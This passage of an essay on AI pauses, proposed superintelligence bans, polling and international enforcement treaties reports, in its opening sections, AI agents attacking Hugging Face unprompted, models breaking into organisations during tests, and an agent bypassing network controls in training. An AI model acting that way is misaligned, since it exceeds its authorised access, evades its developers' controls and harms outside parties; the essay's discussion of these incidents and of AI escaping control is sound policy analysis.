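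Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change exempts Anthropic when a pause would hurt it most, which is when such a promise is supposed to matter. The company had a serious reason, since stopping alone in a race may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But a person under temptation also has reasons. People discover that a promise was a mistake when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when they most want to believe it was one. An outsider can't easily tell a real discovery from wishful thinking. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast in advance so that the decision wouldn't depend on his own judgment while he was tempted.

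The pauses companies made in 2026 followed accidents, not earlier promises. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

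OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed network controls during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

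In each of these pauses, the company imposed the limit on itself and decided when to lift it. The pauses were self-restraint but not precommitment in Elster's sense, because nothing outside the company held it to its decision. They were still meaningful, since delays are expensive for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. But stopping for two weeks after an embarrassing accident is easier than promising in advance to stop for as long as safety requires, and Anthropic's new policy shows how hard the latter is. The outside evaluators whom both companies promised to admit in September could tell the public what they saw, but could not stop either company from restarting. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month provides for outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

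### Restraint before dependence

Elster's theory implies that timing matters, because people can bind themselves only while doing so is easier than resisting later. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, applies similar reasoning to AI. He lists fifteen developments, including society's dependence on AI, that could leave governments unable to restrain the technology even if they came to think it necessary.

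As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, the drawbacks of restricting it become more obvious. Investors also spend money expecting progress to continue, as they already do on data centres. Barnett accepts that the public may have good reasons to want more AI, such as medical breakthroughs or machines that take over dangerous work. He considers dependence on AI difficult to reverse.

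He rates several other developments as almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. A government that waits until after training may therefore have to watch a great many small sites instead of a few large ones. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove to a rival country that no copies remain.

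Meanwhile the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, a factor of 3 would cut that to about 410 in five years, and a factor of 60 would cut it to about 28 in two. Nobody can say how few chips would make a ban unenforceable, or recognise the date when that happens. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early.

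He wants them to track chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, work on ways to monitor how people use the chips, require companies to report what their systems can do, and start talks between the United States and China. He doesn't ask them to stop AI development now. These measures would leave the decision about a halt to later voters, which answers part of Jefferson's complaint. But Barnett also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers, who would have to rent computing from large data centres instead. Those buyers would lose some independence for the sake of a ban that might never come.

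If people in 2040 depend on AI and like it, it isn't obvious why the fears people had in 2026 should outweigh their satisfaction. Elster offered one answer in 1979: someone who prefers not to leave a situation may never have chosen to enter it. A population that can't imagine life without AI might have refused it if asked beforehand. But the same argument applies to a ban, since people who grew up under one might be content with it only because they had never known anything else.

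Barnett's argument about dependence is also weaker than the rest of his case. The restrictions he has in mind would let people keep using existing systems, so a country could rely heavily on today's AI and still forbid the next generation. Dependence would be an obstacle mainly if the economy came to need constant progress. The better reason to act early is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

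## The proposed prohibition of superintelligence

Barnett proposes that governments prepare for a halt but not order one yet. Other campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence now, and in September 2026 lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would do so.

### The statement and the bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), notes that the signers ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to the Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until there is "strong public buy-in" and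 "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.

One condition for lifting the ban could be met long before the other. If scientists agreed that a particular design was safe but most people still didn't want it, the ban would stay. It would no longer be preventing a catastrophe, so its supporters would need another reason, and Mill would not have accepted the majority's dislike as one. If most people wanted to go ahead while scientists were still worried, the ban would protect the minority who refused the risk, but defending it for the majority's own sake would be paternalistic. The statement also does not specify who would measure scientific agreement or public support, or in which countries.

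Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI, went further and drafted a law for Britain with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who tries to build such a system, or recklessly risks building one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

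The draft also bans the automation of AI research, with the same penalties, and requires the home secretary to restrict AI skills that might lead to superintelligence, such as hacking. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres but not private homes, so the draft avoids the home searches that make drug possession laws so intrusive. Developers could not use good intentions as a defence. The draft has no provision for lifting the ban, although a later Parliament could repeal it.

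Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. His version uses almost exactly the same definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* The government refused to support it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were looking at narrower measures against national security risks. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind a week later, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally its first debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to get much further, since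 bills from individual members rarely become law.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that "advanced" generally means trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many. During the pause, nobody could train or modify an advanced system, or release a new one. Individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could get up to 20 years in prison.

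The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say that chatbots already fit that description. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The change makes it less likely that voters will get a wider ban than they expected, as many did with the Volstead Act. But the pause on advanced AI would still cover much more than superintelligence.

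Both American bills were still in committee in November, and they lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The new Congress may be friendlier to a ban. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted for a ban and Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him.

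ControlAI has also shown a draft US bill to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti says it would ban superintelligence and leave other AI development alone, which makes it narrower than the Sanders and Casar bill. He objects to merely slowing the industry because he thinks that would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

### The reasons supporters give

Nearly all the reasons supporters gave for these proposals concern harm to others. Sanders called AI an existential threat and objected to "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" writing their own rules. Casar warned that superintelligence could kill countless people, whether a person misused it or it acted alone. Miotti wrote that if any country built it, it would threaten every nation and citizen. Sobel called it a national security threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)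 quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

Some supporters also complained of unfairness. *The perpetual technological cage* explains that its writer signed the 2025 statement because everyone would share the risks of a superintelligence built without global agreement, while only some would share the gains. The Future of Life Institute complained that companies were going ahead without broad public consent. Neither complaint is paternalistic, since people who object to a risk that others impose on them aren't asking anyone to manage their lives. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that regulation is also owed to later generations, who can't object for themselves.

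Soft paternalism appears in one part of ControlAI's draft. The home secretary must restrict certain AI skills, including the ability to persuade, manipulate or deceive people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm "to themselves or to others". The harms include psychosis and lasting social isolation. If a machine deceives someone into cutting off her friends, she hasn't chosen freely, so protecting her is soft paternalism. But the definition also includes persuasion. Protecting a competent adult from being persuaded to make a dangerous solo voyage by accurate information and sound arguments would be hard paternalism. The draft partly guards against this by excluding expression and other conduct protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. It also treats manipulation mainly as a sign that a system is approaching superintelligence, so protecting the persuaded person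 seems to be a secondary purpose.

The Future of Life Institute's list of dangers includes economic displacement and the erosion of dignity and human control, which are harder to classify. A worker who loses her job to a machine is worse off, but Mill didn't think losing to a competitor justified interference. A law to preserve human dignity would be hard paternalism toward people who gladly let machines make their decisions, but it would protect other people from having their control taken away by choices that weren't theirs.

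Supporters have an incentive to talk about extinction even if they mainly dislike what AI is doing to work or culture, as Bernstein warned about collective harm in general. One test of their motive is whether they would lift the ban if the danger turned out to be small. The 2025 statement at least makes safety one of its conditions for lifting the ban, whereas neither bill's ban on superintelligence has a stated end.

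### People who doubt the danger or fear the loss

A writer who has worked with computers almost since the industry began replies in the online magazine Persuasion to an earlier piece there by Miotti. The writer thinks the fear of extinction depends on three mistakes. People treat intelligence as a measurable quantity, when it is a subjective judgement more like beauty. They expect programs that write better programs to keep improving without limit, although almost every real process levels off. They also imagine that machines will develop goals of their own.

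The objection about intelligence counts against the American bill, which compares AI with human cognitive performance. It matters less to ControlAI's draft, which would ban a system that could disable the police regardless of how its intelligence is rated. Self-improvement probably levels off, but it could do so far above human ability. The claim about goals looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, though an attack on one company is far less extreme than a plan to exterminate humanity.

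If the sceptics are right, a ban would deprive people of a great deal and protect nobody. It still wouldn't be paternalistic on Grill's view, in which paternalism depends on the reasons people act on. Lawmakers who wrongly believe they are protecting the public from a few companies are mistaken about the danger, but they aren't claiming to know better than other people how those people should live.

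The *Persuasion* article also stresses the benefits that a ban could prevent. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help scientists design a vaccine against it, or a universal vaccine that also worked against natural viruses. It might help against asteroids, climate change or the collapse of food supplies. The usual answer is that ordinary AI could do these things and would remain legal, but ControlAI's draft could also restrict some of that work. It would make developers filter their training data to keep systems from learning to design biological weapons, and manage related abilities that use the same techniques, which are likely to include vaccine design. The draft does require the home secretary to explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than the danger requires, which gives critics a chance to object.

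Other opponents accept that the risk is real and would take it anyway, for reasons like those in Bostrom's life-expectancy model. They have the strongest grounds to object to the ban as paternalistic, because nobody can accuse them of misunderstanding the danger.

### What the polls asked

Campaigners say that most people are on their side, and surveys broadly agree, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

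| Who asked whom | What they asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, a research group, 2023: 2,444 US adults | A six-month pause on some AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025: 2,344 British adults | Making developers prove that AI is safe before release | 87% for |
| YouGov for ControlAI, in the same survey | Banning AI that is smarter than humans | 60% for |
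| Gallup, spring 2025: 3,128 US adults | Keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for, against 9% who preferred speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025: 2,000 US adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% for fast, unregulated development |

YouGov asked the same British respondents both questions in the table, so the drop from 87 to 60 percent can't come from a difference in the sample. More than a quarter of them wanted proof of safety without wanting a ban. Wording affected the American polls on a pause too. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favour across several versions of the question in spring 2023. Rethink Priorities suggested that its own lower figure might reflect more neutral wording.

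thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the 64 percent as agreement with the 2025 statement. But that figure combines people who would wait for proof with people who would never build superintelligence, and the first group might disagree with the second once the proof arrived. Few people will say that they want a dangerous technology before anyone has shown it to be safe. A question that mentioned delayed cures, or a rival country that kept going, would probably find less support, and one that mentioned the attack on Hugging Face would probably find more.

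Wiblin reports that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, but someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ban. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is even weaker evidence of support for a ban, because it would include voters who were angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills.

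### Laws that people give themselves

If a parliament passed a ban with this much public support, supporters of the ban could say that the people had restrained themselves. The classic statement of this idea is in *The Social Contract* (1762), where the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that obeying a law we prescribe to ourselves is freedom. He argued that citizens who make their laws together have no master, because the same laws bind them all.

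The German philosopher Immanuel Kant took up the idea and combined it with an attack on paternalism. In a 1793 essay he called paternal government, which treats its subjects as children who can't tell what is good for them, the greatest despotism imaginable. He thought lawmakers should ask whether a whole people *could* agree to a law. A law giving one class hereditary privileges fails this test because the other classes couldn't agree to it. A war tax that falls on everyone equally passes even if many citizens think the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable and citizens aren't in a position to judge.

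A ban on superintelligence looks more like Kant's example of a war tax than his example of hereditary privilege. If the danger might be real, a whole people could agree to a ban, including those who doubt the danger. But Kant's test requires only that agreement be possible, so passing it does little to show that a ban is better than the alternatives. The test also doesn't permit the government to defend a ban by claiming to know what would make its subjects happy.

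An obvious objection to Rousseau is that people who vote against a law haven't given it to themselves. Rousseau himself asked how they can be free if they have to obey laws they opposed. He answered that citizens vote on whether a proposal serves the common good, which he called the general will. In his view, those who lose the vote learn that they were mistaken about this, and they would not really have wanted their mistake to become law.

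In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members on a factual question. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, but if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Voters who have all read the same frightening or reassuring article aren't independent, and nobody knows whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong about superintelligence.

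Condorcet's result does not settle differences in what people want. A dying man who would accept a 5 percent risk of extinction for a cure may be wrong about the size of the risk, but losing a vote doesn't show that he is wrong about how much he wants to live. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff concluded in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that only a unanimous direct democracy would let everyone obey only themselves. So a law that a people gives itself can still be paternalistic toward some of its members. A democratic vote removes the complaint that the Aboriginal communities had about an outside government, but not the complaint of an individual who is outvoted.

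When everyone must share one outcome, though, a vote may still be the fairest way to choose it. Erik Hoel, the American neuroscientist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, compares voters with the passengers of United Flight 93, who voted on 11 September 2001 before attacking their hijackers. No passenger could opt out, since those who preferred to sit still would die in the same crash. Hoel similarly wants voters to take control from the AI companies, and he thinks superintelligence would take away children's freedom to govern themselves. He quotes the political writer Thomas Paine, who called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of tyrannies. Paine's objection also applies to a permanent ban, though a ban would be easier to undo than a superintelligence.

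### One ban and a hundred people

Suppose a society of 100 people is deciding whether to ban superintelligence. Fifty-five want the ban for their own safety, 20 know too little to have a view, 15 understand the danger and would accept it for the sake of cures, and 10 want to build the system. Parliament passes a ban that punishes only builders, with the aim of keeping all 100 people alive.

On the willing majority view, the 55 votes would settle the question for everyone. Grill's test requires that a person benefit from the restraint on herself, so the question has to be answered separately for each group. The same follows from Mill's point that a sales ban also restricts buyers.

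The 55 consent to the ban, so it is not paternalistic toward them by Grill's test. They also have no complaint as buyers, because they don't want what it prohibits.

The 20 uninformed people haven't consented, but the ban protects them by stopping the builders, so by Grill's test it isn't paternalistic toward them. As possible buyers, some of them may have lost a cure they would have wanted had they known about it. If Parliament ignored that interest because it thought uninformed people would choose badly, that would be soft paternalism, and the best remedy would be to inform them and ask again.

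The two approaches differ most over the 15. The ban isn't paternalistic toward them by Grill's test, since their safety also comes from stopping the builders. Mill's point makes the loss of the cures harder to dismiss. Parliament has prevented the 15 from taking a gamble they want to take, partly to save their lives. They can fairly say that Parliament has overruled them about their own good, even though the police will never arrest them.

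Grill's verdict seems right if the 15 would only have waited for a product to appear. If they had hired the 10 to build it, the ban would resemble a law that stops a surgeon from operating on a willing patient. In order to protect the 15, Parliament would be stopping them from buying the product, which is paternalistic by Grill's test too. Mill would allow the ban in either case, because the gamble also endangers the 75 people who haven't agreed to it.

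The law punishes only the 10 builders. As with developers in a race, the only paternalistic reason for the ban is to save a builder from his own system, and Parliament could keep the ban without it. Mill's point about buyers adds nothing here, since the law restricts the builders as makers.

| Group | Grill's test | Mill's point about buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 55 want the ban | Not paternalised, because they consent | No loss, because they don't want the product |
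| 20 are uninformed | Not paternalised, because their safety comes from stopping the builders | Some lose an option they might have wanted |
| 15 accept the risk for cures | Not paternalised, unless they hired the builders | Restricted against their will, partly to save their own lives |
| 10 want to build | Paternalised only if the aim is to save them from their own work | Doesn't apply to them as makers |

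A pollster who asked the 100 and didn't accept "don't know" as an answer could report anything from 55 to 75 percent support for the ban, depending on how the question's wording swayed the 20 who don't know. If those 20 learned more and split evenly, the ban would have 65 supporters. The level of support wouldn't change how the law affects the 15, but it would change how confident Parliament could be that it was carrying out the public's wishes.

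### A global citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is one way to find out what people would think about an issue if they were informed. Organisers choose members at random, usually adjusting for age, sex and region so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners on each side, question them, discuss the issue for weeks or months, and vote on recommendations. In the magazine *Noema* in September 2026, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global citizens' assembly. She had argued in *Open Democracy* (2020) that ordinary citizens chosen by lottery should do much of the work that elected politicians now do.

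Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64 percent of its members voted to allow it without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the questions were different, but they suggest that the assembly's views were not far from the public's. In 2021 a similar Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world discussed the climate crisis online and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

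A global assembly on superintelligence would include people who would not be consulted under either Sobel's bill or the American one. If it had 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China, about 40 from the United States and eight from Britain. That would be fair to the billions of people who would share the risk and have no vote in the United States. But it would give the American government little reason to accept the result, and members from some countries might be afraid to disagree publicly with their own governments.

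The assembly's verdict would not amount to consent either, because only a thousand of the world's eight billion people would have learned about the risk through it. The verdict would show what people would probably think if they had the time and the evidence. That is closer to Kant's test of whether a people could agree to a law than to a patient's actual consent. Members who wanted to accept the risk for the chance of a cure might still lose the vote, but they would have had the chance to persuade the others, which a telephone poll doesn't offer. The organisers could also publish the minority's reasons with the result. Governments would then decide whether to follow the assembly's advice, which would not be binding.

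## Enforcing an AI ban on states that reject it

A national parliament can impose a ban on citizens who voted against it, but no legislature makes laws for the whole world. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, a rule codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A worldwide ban on superintelligence therefore needs either the agreement of every state able to build one or a justification for stopping the states that refuse.

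### The proposed treaties

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. Members could not train any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and would need approval for training runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI systems. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, and the halt could last for decades.

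To help detect cheating, members would move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Research is harder to monitor than chips, but Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The United States and China would also use their intelligence services to check on each other.

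Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has nearly the same rules for chips and inspections as the MIRI draft but shares power more widely. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the fifteen seats on its council, elected countries would hold the rest, and a majority could order an inspection. In the MIRI draft, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, while a smaller member could not.

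Other campaigners want a looser arrangement. Miotti proposes a coalition of strong countries, with no global regulator, that would ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that countries too weak to compete should band together to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building it.

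Governments have agreed to much less. The main result of a September summit was an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists secure channels between American and Chinese officials among the early steps toward its treaty, but neither agreement between Trump and Xi limits what anyone may build.

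### States that stay out

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Both drafts allow members to use trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council to pressure a state that tries to build superintelligence. If these fail, or in an emergency, a member could take what the drafts call "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips or destroying the hardware by military force.

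The drafts limit this power. A member needs credible evidence, must use no more force than necessary, must publish its reasons and must stop once the threat has gone. It may not annex territory or change the target's government. But a single member can act on its own judgement, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to treat the action as aggression, but a target that never signed may still do so.

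Yudkowsky and Soares also set a low threshold for enforcement, because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous. Their treaty would treat anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation as trying to create superintelligence. This would apply to many projects that aren't dangerous. A country that trained a system the size of GPT-4 to translate its own languages could face the same response as one that wanted to dominate the world.

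Both drafts appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far it lets a state strike first. The classic test for striking first comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that takes months doesn't meet that test. Supporters of the treaty can reply that by the time the danger is instant, the system will already exist and it may be too late to stop it.

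A member that cheats agreed to enforcement in advance, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, but a state that refused to sign never agreed to it. Under the MIRI draft, a member could leave with a year's notice, during which the others could make sure that it kept no means of building a superintelligence.

### Mill and Walzer on intervention

Mill published "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" in 1859, the same year as *On Liberty*. The essay criticized the British government for resisting the Suez Canal. Mill thought it indefensible for a country to protect its own trade by obstructing a project that would benefit humanity. He also wrote that a war of aggression to spread an idea was as criminal as one for territory or revenue.

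Mill generally opposed sending armies to free a people from its own rulers. He believed that people who would not fight for their liberty would not keep it for long if foreigners gave it to them. If a foreign power was holding them down, another country could intervene to restore the balance. He denied this protection to "barbarians", who he said "have no rights as a nation" except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one. This extended to foreign policy the exception in *On Liberty* that permits despotism over "barbarians" for their own improvement. The UN rejected that reasoning in Resolution 1514.

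His argument for leaving civilised nations alone is mostly about what is good for them, and it doesn't transfer to superintelligence. People may need to win their own liberty to keep it, but others can secure their survival for them.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer defended non-intervention in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that people who share a history are entitled to a political life of their own, even one that outsiders think unjust. In "The Moral Standing of States" (1980) he added that foreigners usually know too little about a country to decide that its government doesn't suit its people. He imagined that Sweden had a chemical that, if put in Algeria's water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. Walzer thought Sweden should not use it, because it would destroy the Algerians' political and religious culture.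 The philosopher David Luban objected that Walzer's view protects dictators whose subjects never chose them. Walzer did allow intervention to stop massacres, enslavement and mass expulsions.

A people's right to its own political life doesn't include a right to endanger its neighbours. Walzer lets a state strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would be much more dangerous if the state waited. An AI project might meet the last two conditions, but developers who could lose control of their system don't intend to hurt anyone. That seems a poor reason to let them continue, since we stop reckless drivers even though they don't intend harm. Intent matters more as evidence of danger. An army gathering on a border is easy to recognise as a threat, whereas the danger of a training run depends on a theory that many experts dispute.

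### Saving others and saving the target

Suppose a country of 80 million people, 1 percent of humanity, starts to build a superintelligence. If the system escaped control and killed everyone, 99 of every 100 victims would be foreigners, even if the country had voted unanimously for the project. Other states that stopped the project to protect themselves would therefore be applying Mill's harm principle rather than acting paternalistically.

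But a coalition that stopped the project would probably also claim to be saving those 80 million people. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty denies chips to outsiders "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Protecting the parties is self-defence, but "all life" includes the people who rejected the treaty. As with a national ban, under Grill's test, saving them is paternalistic only toward those who knowingly accept the risk and are helping to build the system.

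The treaty's supporters also tend to describe states that refuse as mistaken about their own interests. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) expects some powerful actors to fall for "the false promise of winning the race", and Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. This treats a government that refuses like Mill's traveller, who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. Some governments may be ignorant, but others may have read the same arguments and found them weak.

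Even if the coalition acted only to protect itself, the target state would have a complaint that the losing side in a national vote doesn't. Sceptics in Britain can campaign against a British ban and elect a Parliament that repeals it. States have no public authority above them of the kind van Dijk and Bernstein relied on, apart from a Security Council that any of its five permanent members can block, so the enforcers would be judging their own case.

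Uncertainty also makes other reasons for a ban more tempting. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would help with mass unemployment and the misuse of AI, so people who don't fear a loss of control may still support it. But if a country puts only its own workers out of a job, that is mostly its own affair, and outsiders who stopped it for the workers' sake would be acting paternalistically.

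Using force to stop an AI project could also kill people. Suppose a coalition believes that a nuclear-armed country's project has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and that attacking it would certainly end the project but carry a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion. Letting the project go ahead would mean 800 million expected deaths, compared with 100 million from the attack. But if the project's true risk is 1 percent, letting it go ahead would mean 80 million expected deaths, and the attack would be worse. The decision would depend on a risk estimate that the target disputes and nobody can check. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a related proposal for great powers to threaten attacks on each other's AI projects, and recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead.

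### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Both drafts borrow heavily from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In return, they promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

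The treaty has probably worked better than its critics feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and nine have it today. Alliances also helped, because countries under American protection had less need for their own bomb.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. India could have joined only by giving up the right to have nuclear weapons, which China kept, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid". The United States and others imposed sanctions after India's tests that year, but in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that refuse full inspections.

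Critics also accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their side of the bargain. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them American or Russian. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, members of the nonproliferation treaty failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a review of it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to one regional issue, Iran, while the disarmament campaigner Seth Shelden blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the members still divided in November.

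The case of Iran shows how enforcement can look to its target. Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel doesn't, yet Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Israel had reason to fear an Iranian bomb, but it was using force to deny Iran a weapon that Israel already had. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that the United States later criticised Iran for keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the attack may have made inspection harder. Scher and colleagues list these strikes among the precedents for their Protective Actions.

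A ban on superintelligence would avoid the most obvious unfairness of the nuclear treaty, because no state would be allowed to have one. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that governments would not be allowed to build superintelligence either. Some inequality would remain, since the leading countries would keep their existing systems and, judging by the payoff table, a freeze is worth more to whoever is ahead. A ban would also be less able to tolerate outsiders than the nuclear treaty, which has survived four of them. Supporters of an AI ban believe that one superintelligence could be fatal, so they would have to press holdouts much harder.

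### Conditions for self-defence

Five conditions help to separate self-defence from guardianship, and the MIRI draft does better on some than on others.

| | Closer to self-defence | Closer to guardianship | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | People in other countries | Mainly the target's own people | Everyone, if the danger is real |
| Evidence | Inspectors or spies find a dangerous project | The target rejects the enforcers' estimate of the risk | Credible evidence, but with a very low training limit |
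| Rules | Enforcers give up the same work | Enforcers keep what they forbid | Same limits for all, but two countries in charge |
| Aim | End the project and leave | Reform the country | No annexation or regime change |
| Judge | A body in which the target has a say | The enforcers alone | Review by the council after the event |

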